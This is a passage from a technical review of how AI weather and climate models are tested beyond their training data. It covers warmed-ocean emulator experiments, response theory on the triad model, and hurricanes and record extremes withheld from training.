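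The swell travelled coherently across the ocean basins, and the winds generated new waves much like those in an ordinary forecast. However, the edge of the Antarctic sea ice, beyond which waves die out, ended up too far north. This version of the model had no sea-ice variable and apparently derived the ice edge from the initial waves, which the test had erased.

Hahner and colleagues judged the swell from maps. A stricter check could compare how far the swell travels in the forecast with the distance expected from theory. In deep water, the energy of waves with period T travels at gT/(4π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For these periods, that is 20 to 23 m/s, or about 3,400 to 4,000 km in two days.

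The team also took a version of the model that includes sea ice, removed all the ice from its starting state, and ran the forecast for two months. In runs starting in February, the ice returned first in the Arctic, and in runs starting in August, first in the Antarctic. In both cases it spread faster than it thickened, as in physical models. If the ice had reappeared everywhere at once, that would have suggested the model was reconstructing it from traces in other variables. But the team had also warmed the water by up to 2 °C where the ice had been, which delays refreezing, so the slow return is partly a result of the set-up.

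### Balance between wind and pressure

Testers can also check ordinary forecasts for geostrophic balance, without adding a disturbance. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather's typhoons had realistic warm cores and roughly the right relation between temperature and pressure. The model did less well on the relation between pressure and wind, which two physical models reproduced well at every forecast length.

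AI models tend to blur small scales, where departures from balance are largest, and this complicates such comparisons. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) therefore smoothed ERA5 until it was as blurred as each model's output. Most of the differences then disappeared, and three models (GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather) were about as close to balance as ERA5.

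Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, found a clearer failure in Bris, a Norwegian model with a fine grid of 2.5 km over northern Europe and a coarse one elsewhere. They compared its forecasts of Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023, with those of a physical model on the same fine grid. Bris predicted wind speed better by the usual measure of average error. But even where geostrophic balance should nearly hold, its winds departed from balance much more than those of the physical model, and the gap grew with the length of the forecast. Air that spreads out horizontally has to be replaced from above or below, and at small scales this link between horizontal and vertical motion largely disappeared in Bris.

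Fine-scale noise caused the imbalance. The balanced wind depends on the slope of the pressure surface, so a small height error between nearby points produces a large slope error. At the latitude of the Netherlands, a spurious height difference of 10 cm implies a wind error of more than 3 m/s between points 2.5 km apart, but less than 0.3 m/s between points 31 km apart, as in ERA5. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged each value over a square of 13 by 13 grid points, most of the imbalance disappeared. Bris therefore seems to get the large-scale balance roughly right, and its average error does not reveal the noise.

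### Whether correcting one variable corrects the others

In the atmosphere, temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another. A warmer layer of air is thicker, so temperature affects the height of the pressure surfaces, and the slope of those surfaces drives the wind. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested whether correcting one of these variables in four AI models improves the others. They ran each model freely for 30 days, long enough for its errors to level off near their maximum. For the next 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures, every six hours, with those from a reanalysis. A state with the real temperatures and the wrong winds is unlike anything in the training data, but the winds should still improve if the model is physically consistent.

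Their score is the percentage by which the replacement reduces the error in another variable, compared with a run without it. They also replaced the winds and the heights in separate runs. Averaged over all pairs of variables, the scores were 52% for Prithvi WxC, 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNet V2 and 21% for GraphCast. GraphCast often got worse in the tropics. Correcting its temperatures raised its error in the 500 hPa height by 162% at 14°N. When the team replaced temperatures at all 37 of its levels, the model became unstable and produced a wind of nearly 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented this. The exact ranking is uncertain because each score comes from a single run with one starting date, and GraphCast's errors were already growing quickly without any replacement.

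A model could also get a positive score without any physics, because a table of which winds usually accompany which temperatures would reduce the error too. This matters most near the equator, where the right answer is in dispute. The Coriolis force vanishes there, so temperature constrains the wind less directly. Jule Charney and colleagues found in 1969 that a physical model could still recover tropical winds from temperatures, but a 2000 study with a more detailed model found that this required unrealistically accurate temperatures. At 2°N, perfect temperatures reduced the wind error by 52% in Aurora and 31% in Prithvi WxC, and Prithvi WxC kept most of its improvement when the team added realistic errors. Diggikar and colleagues interpret the tropical results as confirming Charney's finding, but the learned models may be using correlations in their training data. The experiment didn't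 include a modern physical model, so there is no independent answer to check them against.

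## Climate emulators given a warmer ocean

Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather followed a local disturbance for a few days. But climate scientists usually want to know the forced response, which is how average temperatures, winds and rainfall change after a lasting change in something outside the atmosphere. Climate emulators are learned models that simulate decades of weather with a small fraction of the usual computation, which makes them attractive for estimating forced responses. However, the recent past contains only a little warming to learn from. One check is to make the ocean several degrees warmer than in the training data and see what the emulator does over land.

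*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for eight emulators from six groups. AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, copies a format that climate scientists introduced in 1989 to compare physical models. Every model receives the same monthly sea temperatures and sea ice and simulates the atmosphere above them. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then ran each one five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, so the last ten years were a held-out test. One model, DLESyM, instead kept its earlier training period of 1983 to mid-2016, which slightly overlaps the held-out decade.

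The rules excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs. Its concentration rose steadily over the training period, so a network could infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened, such as the major El Niños (warmings of the tropical Pacific that recur every few years). The models could still learn some effects of greenhouse gases indirectly, because the sea warmed over the same decades.

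### Warming the whole ocean by 2 K and 4 K

In one set of warmed runs, the groups added 2 K to the sea temperature everywhere and in every month; in another, they added 4 K. Physical models agree that air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and that air over land warms more. Moisture explains much of the difference. Warmer sea air carries more water vapour, which releases heat when it condenses higher up, so the upper air warms more than the surface. Winds spread this upper-air warmth over the continents. Land air is drier, so condensation heats the air above it less, and the surface temperature has to rise further to match the same upper-air warming.

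Henn and colleagues write that there is "no definitive ground truth" for these runs. Nobody has observed the warmer world they simulate, and physical models disagree about the details. The reference answer therefore combines theory with results from trusted simulators. The team's maps include only one physical model for comparison, GFDL-CM4 from a US government laboratory, and only for 4 K of warming. This evidence is enough to reject an emulator whose continents cool when the ocean warms, but not to mark one down for being half a degree off.

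Three of the emulators cooled the land. The table omits one of the eight models because it is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD with the same underlying atmosphere. The bias columns give each model's average error in near-surface air temperature over land, measured against ERA5 in the ordinary historical runs. They are taken from *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026).

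| Model | Value used at land points, which have no sea temperature | Bias 1979–2014 (K) | Bias 2015–2024 (K) | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Learned land values | +0.07 | −0.08 | Close to the physical model |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the ocean, and warmed with it | −0.19 | −0.40 | Close to the physical model |
| ArchesWeather | Historical average, not warmed | +0.14 | −0.07 | Warms, but with no extra warming over land |
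| ArchesWeatherGen | Historical average, not warmed | +0.16 | −0.18 | Warms, but with no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | The model's own land temperature | +0.09 | −0.60 | Land cools, ocean air warms too little |
| cBottle-1.3 | Constant 290 K, not warmed | +0.09 | −0.65 | Land cools, ocean air warms too little |
| MD-1.5 v0.9 | Historical average, not warmed | −0.47 | −1.15 | Land cools, ocean air warms too little |

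Nobody would have expected this from the historical scores. Most of the emulators had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4. Over land, ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle-1.3 were within 0.1 K of ERA5 during the training period, while the five physical models that Landsberg and colleagues examined ranged from 0.86 K too cold to 2.82 K too warm. This comparison favours the emulators, because they were trained on ERA5 and the physical models were not fitted to it. Most emulators also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better than GFDL-CM4. El Niño does change sea temperature, but the training data contain several El Niños, each with its warm water concentrated in the tropical Pacific, and no year in which the whole ocean was 2 K warmer.

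The held-out decade contained an easily missed warning. ACE2.1-ERA5's bias fell by 0.69 K between the two periods, which means it simulated 0.69 K less warming over land than ERA5 shows. The shortfalls were 0.74 K for cBottle-1.3, 0.68 K for MD-1.5, and between 0.15 and 0.34 K for the other four models. So the three emulators that cooled the land under a warmer ocean had already missed the most historical warming. This pattern is suggestive at best, because a random choice of three of the seven models would match one time in 35, and two of the seven are closely related. Still, the change in a model's error over time seems to have been more informative here than the size of the error.

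### Filling in sea temperatures over land

Sea temperature maps have no values over land, but most neural networks require a number at every point. The groups filled the gaps in different ways, which could have affected the results.

In cBottle-1.3, every land point is set to 290 K in both training and the warmed runs, so adding 4 K to the ocean alone makes the land 4 K colder relative to the sea than in training. A network sensitive to the contrast between neighbouring points could respond as if the land were colder, which might produce the cooling that appeared. In DLESyM, the land values are filled in from the ocean on either side, so the experiment raised them too. DLESyM also receives a map of land and sea, which should help it learn to disregard those values but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its good result is a little less impressive than NeuralGCM-HRD's because its input included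 warmer values over land.

Still, the filling method alone doesn't explain why the models' results differ. The two ArchesWeather models kept their land values fixed, as cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 did, but they warmed the land. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD needed no filling because both combine sea temperatures with other values over land, yet they produced opposite results. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter, such as the architecture and how strongly it responds to a global change.

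Accumulated error can't be the general explanation either. Most of the emulators run on their own output, as Pangu-Weather does in longer forecasts, so a small error can grow. But cBottle-1.3 also cooled the land, and it generates each snapshot of the atmosphere from the sea temperatures and other inputs, not from the previous snapshot. Rerunning cBottle-1.3's 4 K experiment with 294 K at the land points would show how much of the cooling comes from filling.

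### Separating carbon dioxide from ocean warming

Leaving out carbon dioxide as an input may have hurt some models. An earlier version of ACE2 that included it reproduced the historical warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think its removal is the likely reason that ACE2.1-ERA5 did not. But the omission doesn't obviously explain cooling. Carbon dioxide warms the land somewhat even when sea temperatures are fixed, so a model without that input should attribute this warming to the sea and overestimate the effect of a warmer sea.

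Putting carbon dioxide back as an input creates a different problem, because carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that land warming is 1.3S + 0.2C, where S is the ocean's warming and C is the rise in carbon dioxide, in units chosen so that C = S throughout the training data. A model that computes 0.2S + 1.3C fits those data perfectly, since both formulas give 1.5S. If the ocean warms by 4 K with no rise in carbon dioxide, the correct answer is 5.2 K, but the model gives 0.8 K.

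Something similar happened to emulators in the ACE2 family. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained on historical simulations by SHiELD, a physical model. When its developers supplied the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the emulator's warming trend was unrealistically small. Another version was trained on SHiELD simulations of stable climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It reproduced a climate with three times today's level, which was not in its training data but lies between the training cases. When the developers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the emulator's atmosphere warmed fully within about 90 days. It violated conservation of energy by warming so fast, since in reality the ocean would delay the warming for much longer.

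The developers fixed much of this by changing the training data. They added SHiELD runs in which sea temperature rose steadily while carbon dioxide took random values, so that neither predicted the other. The resulting emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, separated the two effects better and did about as well as the two earlier versions on their strongest tests. It used roughly 25% fewer training samples than either. They tested it on combinations they had kept out of training, including an ocean 4 K warmer.

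Training on a simulator also provides a definite reference answer, which AIMIP lacked, because SHiELD can simulate any combination of sea temperature and carbon dioxide. But the test measures agreement with SHiELD, which does not establish agreement with the Earth, as Beucler and colleagues point out. They call good historical performance "necessary but insufficient" for trusting a climate model. They also propose that, at a minimum, users should be able to vary each outside influence independently and developers should test the model well outside its training data.

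### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

The Earth's energy balance depends on where the ocean warms as well as how much. Climate scientists call this dependence on location the pattern effect. When the eastern tropical Pacific warms, the low clouds above it thin out and reflect less sunlight to space, so the Earth retains more energy. When the western Pacific warms, deep storms carry the heat upwards and winds spread it at high altitude. The warmer air above the cool eastern Pacific traps moisture near the surface, so low cloud increases and reflects more sunlight to space.

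To measure it, they warm one patch of ocean in an atmosphere model, usually by 1 to 4 K, and record the change in the Earth's net radiation. Repeating this for every patch gives a set of sensitivities Gᵢ, known as a Green's function. If the responses simply add up, the effect of any warming pattern is

change in net radiation = G₁ΔT₁ + G₂ΔT₂ + … ,

where ΔTᵢ is the warming of patch i. The AIMIP experiment is the special case in which every ΔTᵢ is the same. A model could get that total right through errors that cancel, so warming patches separately is a stricter test.

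In 2025, Van Loon and colleagues gave a warmer ocean to a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. Falasca reports in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2026) that the emulator did not quantitatively capture the link between sea temperature and radiation. He adds that Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem can be overcome in this case, but he doubts that such fixes will work for other kinds of disturbance. To explain why, he uses a system small enough that its true response can be computed.

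### The impulse response

An emulator could face infinitely many disturbances, and nobody can test them all. Linear response theory reduces the problem to one object, as long as the disturbances are small. Take many copies of the system, each with its own random fluctuations, and nudge variable j by a tiny amount δxⱼ at time 0. Let the copies run, and compare the average of variable k at time t with its average in copies that received no nudge. The impulse response operator is the ratio of the two changes as the nudge shrinks to nothing:

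Rₖⱼ(t) = lim δ⟨A(xₖ(t))⟩ / δxⱼ(0).

The angle brackets mean an average over copies. The quantity of interest, A, is xₖ when measuring the response of the mean, and the squared distance of xₖ from the mean when measuring the response of the variance.

A lasting push is just a long series of nudges. The nudge that arrived τ ago still contributes R(τ) times its size, so the total response to a small push fⱼ is the sum of what remains of all of them:

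δ⟨A(xₖ(t))⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ.

An emulator with the right R therefore gives the right response to every sufficiently small push, including those nobody thought to test.

A system with one variable shows how this works. Let x decay towards zero at rate 2 while random noise W disturbs it:

dx = −2x dt + 2 dW.

Without a push, x has mean 0 and variance 2²/(2 × 2) = 1. A nudge to x decays at the same rate as any other deviation from the mean, so the response function for the mean is R(t) = e^(−2t). If a constant push of 0.1 begins at time 0, the formula gives an average shift of ∫₀ᵗ 0.1 e^(−2τ) dτ = 0.05(1 − e^(−2t)). The shift is 0.032 at t = 0.5 and levels off at 0.05.

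Suppose an emulator of this system has learned dx = −x dt + √2 dW. Its variance is 2/(2 × 1) = 1, so its values have exactly the same bell-shaped distribution (the same climate) as the true ones, and comparing averages, variances or extremes cannot tell the two apart. But the same push shifts the emulator's average by 0.1, twice as much as it should.

In this simple case, another check on the undisturbed system would reveal the error. Fluctuations last twice as long in the emulator, and they decay at the same rate as R. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem extends this idea to more complicated systems, and Falasca suggests using it to get approximate reference answers when nobody can run the disturbed experiment. But the theorem requires knowing the variables that matter, and some are usually missing from climate data.

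### An emulator of the triad model

Falasca's test system is the triad model, which Andrew Majda and colleagues designed to imitate the structure of the equations inside climate models. With the settings for his first experiment, it reads

dx₁ = (−2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂) dt

dx₂ = (−x₁ − x₁² − 0.6x₂) dt + 1.2 dW₂

dx₃ = (−x₁ − 0.4x₃) dt + 0.8 dW₃.

The terms x₁x₂ and −x₁² transfer energy between x₁ and x₂ without creating or destroying any, as the movement of air does in the real atmosphere. Falasca ran the system for ten million steps and used the output to train two emulators, a linear one and one that added a small neural network to the linear terms. The reference answers were averages over 100,000 copies of the system, simulated with the original equations. Using the same simulator for training and reference is harmless here because the equations define the system, so they have no errors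 for the emulators to learn.

When the neural emulator received all three variables, it matched their distributions, the persistence of their fluctuations and the response of their means to a nudge in x₁. It nearly matched the response of their variances. It also accurately followed a slowly growing push on x₁, even though the training run contained no pushes. The system's own fluctuations had already carried it through the states that a small push would produce. The linear emulator matched the mean responses only roughly, and its variances did not respond.

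Falasca then made the problem more like climate data by making x₂ and x₃ vary about a hundred times faster than before and giving the emulator only the slow variable x₁. The emulator now had to represent the influence of the hidden variables as noise. An emulator with noise of constant strength got the distribution of x₁ wrong. Its mean took too long to recover from a nudge, and its variance barely responded.

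With the new settings, x₂ enters the equation for x₁ as (0.2 + x₁)x₂. When only x₁ is observed, the rapid changes in x₂ look like noise whose strength depends on x₁. After Falasca added this missing dependence to the emulator, the distribution improved greatly and the variance responded in roughly the right way, though it still recovered too slowly. The remaining error came from memory, because the hidden variables carry traces of the recent past but the emulator's next step depended only on the present value of x₁. When he averaged the training data over every ten steps, which removes most of this memory, the emulator matched the distribution and came close to the correct variance response.

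The choice of variable mattered even more than the treatment of noise. Only an emulator of x₁, the slow variable, could work, because an emulator of a fast variable can't treat the slow one as noise. The choice is obvious in this system, but the atmosphere and ocean have no clean division between slow and fast variables, and no general rule identifies which ones an emulator needs.

### Errors that the mean hides

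The emulators with constant and variable noise had almost the same mean response to a small perturbation, so checking only the mean would have made them look equally good.

The one-variable system shows why. If the square of the noise strength in dx = −2x dt plus noise is 4 + x instead of 4, the average of x still follows the same equation, because noise averages to zero whatever its strength. A push of 0.1 still shifts the mean by 0.05, but the variance settles at (4 + 0.05)/4 = 1.0125 because the push has moved x to where the noise is stronger. With constant noise, the variance stays at exactly 1, because the push shifts every copy of the system by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

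This matters because the damage from climate change depends heavily on extremes, whose frequency depends on the variance as well as the mean. Checking the variance takes a lot of computation. With n independent runs, the random error in an estimated variance is about √(2/(n − 1)) of its value. Detecting a change of 1.25% would take well over 10,000 runs, while the five runs per model in AIMIP give an error of about 70% for a single month at a single place. Pooling many months and places helps, but only an emulator or a very simple model is fast enough to produce ensembles as large as those Falasca used.

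The triad results can't fully explain why three AIMIP models cooled the land. Falasca's pushes were small enough to keep the system within its usual range, so his emulators failed because of hidden variables, not extrapolation. An ocean 4 K warmer adds the problem of extrapolation. Testing smaller amounts of ocean warming would help separate the two causes. If a model already cools the land when the ocean warms by 0.2 K, its response is wrong even close to the training data. If the land warms at 0.2 K and cools at 2 K, extrapolation is the more likely cause. The missed historical warming suggests that at least part of the error is present close to the training data.

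Falasca argues that modellers should choose a few variables suited to the question instead of emulating the whole atmosphere. To study the pattern effect, he described the ocean between 45°S and 45°N by 20 large-scale temperature patterns and added one number for the Earth's net radiation. He trained this emulator on 600 simulated years from GFDL-CM4 with constant carbon dioxide, then gave it the sea temperatures from a run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. After he removed the direct effect of the gas, net radiation in GFDL-CM4 fell by 0.043 watts per square metre each year. The emulator gave 0.034, about four-fifths of that, although its training data contained no forced warming. It also showed the expected opposite effects of the eastern and western Pacific.

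However, he could not complete his own stricter test. Because 600 years provide only 7,200 monthly values, the variance responses changed each time he refitted the noise, so he left them out of the results.

### AI and physical ensembles compared

Users of climate projections often take the spread of results as a guide to uncertainty. Landsberg and colleagues examined this spread in AIMIP by comparing five of the emulators with five physical models. They left cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 out of the main analysis because those two emulators' runs varied too little.

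Over the historical period, the emulators agreed with one another more closely than the physical models did. The variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 K² for the emulators and 2.18 K² for the physical models. This agreement is weak evidence that the emulators are right, because they all learned from the same reanalysis. When the ocean was 2 K warmer, the variance between emulators rose to 1.42 K². The range was 0.78 to 1.70 K², depending partly on which models are included.

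Even that figure probably understates the disagreement, since it omits two of the three models that cooled the land. Landsberg and colleagues also subtract each model's average before computing the variance. If they did this separately for the warmed runs, as their method suggests, the figure leaves out differences in average warming and covers only differences in seasons and individual years.

Physical models also have serious faults. Compared with ERA5, the physical ensemble had larger average errors than the emulators, and its range of monthly values was too wide by more than the emulators' range was too narrow. The emulators' range was only somewhat too narrow, but their hottest months over land (the 99th percentile) were more than 1 K cooler than those of the physical models. Landsberg and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the use. There is a good case for using emulators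 to describe the recent climate with little computing. An emulator trained only on the historical record needs to pass a test like AIMIP's before anyone relies on it for a much warmer ocean.

The spread between runs of a single model doesn't reliably show which emulators have failed. For ACE2.1-ERA5, the variance between its five runs rose from 2.15 to 3.93 K² when the ocean was 2 K warmer, which would have alerted a careful user. MD-1.5 also cooled the land, but the variance between its runs fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.63 K².

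## Weather models trained without the strongest hurricanes

There are no observations of weather over an ocean 4 K warmer, but there are records of past storms. A tester can remove one class of events from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and compare its forecasts for that class with the historical record, much as Li and colleagues did with chemical elements. The tester then knows exactly what the model was trained on, which is rarely true of a finished model. Pangu-Weather, for example, turned artificial lows into hurricanes, but it had trained on decades of real hurricanes.

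Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied this withheld-data design to tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the available record contains no example.

### Removing every strong storm

The team trained FourCastNet, a transformer that forecasts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They edited one copy of the data to remove every snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere within 30° of the equator. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and in ERA5 this threshold roughly separates Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale from Categories 1 and 2.

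Removing the snapshots with strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, and a model might do worse simply because it had less to learn from. The team therefore made a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting other snapshots at random and keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out the strong storms from one ocean basin. The team trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all.

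The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, a threshold that roughly corresponds to Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Intensify fairly realistically, but end up somewhat too weak |
| Random snapshots without strong storms | About the same as with nothing removed |
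| All strong tropical cyclones | Stop intensifying near 988 hPa and barely fall below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions took Lee below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms weakened Lee at first, then strengthened it slowly, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have seen a moderate hurricane and no sign that anything was wrong. When the team started forecasts after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, this version weakened the storm. A few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation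 had become unstable and was about to break down.

The problem did not show up in ordinary scores. The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the tracks of Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on the surrounding large-scale winds.

A check on physical consistency would have missed it too. Air circling a cyclone's centre should nearly satisfy gradient-wind balance,

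g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect. The left side is the inward pressure force, and the right side adds the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the version without strong storms violated it, by similar amounts. So a model can forecast a storm's strength fairly well while breaking the balance, and the balance error did not identify the model that failed.

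The way the team removed strong storms from the training data may explain part of the failure. Training compares the model's forecasts with the next two states of the atmosphere, so the team also had to drop the two snapshots before each snapshot of a strong storm. As a result, no tropical low in the reduced data deepens past 988 hPa within the following 12 hours. A model that fitted those data perfectly would predict that a low at 990 hPa stops deepening, which is close to what happened in the experiment. Removing whole storms wouldn't solve this, because only storms that stayed weak would remain. The full record has the same bias near its most extreme storm, but very few storms come close to that limit. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that FourCastNet did not learn from weak storms how strong ones develop, but it may exaggerate how abruptly a model trained on the full record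 would fail on a storm slightly stronger than any in that record.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because deep lows are common in the middle latitudes, but these lows didn't help the model. They get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds close to the centre. The relation between pressure and wind therefore differs too.

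Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, as the last two rows of the table show. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal where each storm is, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Performance was still worse than with the full data. The version trained without the Western Pacific's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version on only 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. Removing those cyclones also removed about half of all the strong-storm examples, which may explain some of the difference.

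A model could forecast an event stronger than any in its training data for that place either by extrapolating from weaker events or by using equally strong events from elsewhere. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls the second method translocation and uses the distinction to explain a forecast that had looked like successful extrapolation.

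On 16 April 2024, Dubai had its heaviest rain on record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the airport received 144 mm in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. The peak in ERA5, averaged over a 100 km square, was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS (the European Centre's AI model) both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third AI model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

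Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the northern hemisphere, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. To find out whether GraphCast was relying on them, the team trained the finished model further on altered data. They capped the rain in all similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm and left Dubai's records unchanged. The forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm. It still had the right pattern of winds and pressure, and global accuracy hardly changed across 72 test dates.

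Sun and colleagues treat this as causal evidence for translocation and against extrapolation. It is good evidence that what GraphCast learns elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence against extrapolation. Deleting the storms would have left the network with no information about heavy rain, whereas capping them taught it that such storms bring no more than 30 mm. GraphCast uses the same learned weights everywhere, so it would probably apply that false limit in Dubai even if it had been able to extrapolate before. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would be a cleaner test, but the team judged it too expensive.

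They also checked GraphCast on five of the wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023. These brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is within the training range, but the five-day forecasts gave only 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates rain within its training range is unlikely to extrapolate well, but the rarity of such heavy rain in the training data is only one possible cause of the underestimates. Networks trained to minimise squared error also tend to blur small features, because a sharp rain band forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the rain fell and one where it didn't. FuXi's forecast improved from 25 to 44 mm at the shorter lead time, which suggests that blurring caused much of its underestimate.

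### Record heat, cold and wind

Models can be tested outside their training range without retraining if real weather includes events beyond that range. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected such events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value in the test year as record-breaking if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same variable, quarter-degree grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

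The team compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physical model. Over the whole year, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every forecast length, most clearly in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went past the old record. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if each place had a soft limit near its old record. If a forecast could never go past the old record, a day 5 °C beyond it would give an error of at least 5 °C. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate the largest heat and wind records.

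Even the best possible forecasts would show some growth of this kind. Suppose that 90% of the variance in a place's temperature is predictable two days ahead, the rest is chance, and both parts follow bell-shaped distributions. When a day turns out 10 °C above average, chance has usually contributed some of the warmth, and the best possible forecast would on average have been 9 °C above average. For a day 12 °C above average, it would have been 10.8 °C, so the shortfall grows from 1 °C to 1.2 °C. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma, which arises when testers choose cases by their outcome. It doesn't explain the advantage of HRES, because a single run of a physical model that captured the same predictable part would fall short by the same amount on average.

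The choice of reference could also have favoured HRES. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the European Centre's own analyses, and they had also used ERA5 to pick the records. An error in ERA5 that produced a false record would count only against the AI models. To check this, they picked records from the European Centre's analyses and scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use against the same analyses. HRES still did better, even though the fine-tuning data for that version of GraphCast included 2020. It also did better when they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred.

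So the gap is probably real, but Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the AI models can't extrapolate, is less certain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a "record-breaking" value is a record for one place, not necessarily for a global model's whole training set. A record temperature for Siberia in May could be ordinary in Spain. The AI models may have failed to use examples from elsewhere, or may have blurred the peaks as they do for rain. Only a test that controls the training data can separate these causes.

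### Newer models on 178 cyclones

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the original FourCastNet each produce a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Newer probabilistic models produce many different forecasts, which should reduce this averaging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) tested three of these newer models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, and compared their forecasts with those of IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physical model run many times from slightly different starting states.

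The AI models were better at predicting where storms would go. In the 2025 season, FGN gave a higher probability than IFS-ENS to the observed positions of about 90% of the 41 storms scored, and GenCast did so for 78%. The shares were lower in 2021 to 2023, at 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3. But at short and medium range, GenCast and FGN forecast peak winds that were too weak, and each model's forecasts differed too little from one another. IFS-ENS had a peak-wind bias below 10% in 2025.

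These results test a different claim from the FourCastNet experiment, so they don't contradict it. Chalumeau and colleagues used new storms, but the models' training data contained strong cyclones from earlier years, and most storms at or above the minimum strength would have had close counterparts there. Better tracks aren't evidence of extrapolation either, since FourCastNet tracked Category 5 storms just as well after training without any strong cyclones. These scores don't show whether GenCast would forecast a Category 5 storm after training only on weak ones.

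The study does weaken the broader criticism that AI models fail to represent cyclones at all. In GenCast and FGN, stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as consistently as in the reference analyses. The rank correlations were −0.84 and −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. This is a much easier test than gradient-wind balance because rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so halving every wind speed would leave it unchanged.

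### Costs of withholding data

Sun and colleagues had to train each of the 25 FourCastNet networks from random weights, because an already trained model would have learned from the storms they wanted to hide. Training one network took about seven days on four graphics processors, so all 25 needed roughly 700 processor-days. They chose FourCastNet partly because it took much less computation to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They expect current models to fail in the same way, since those models learn much as FourCastNet does, but that is an inference from one model and one type of storm.

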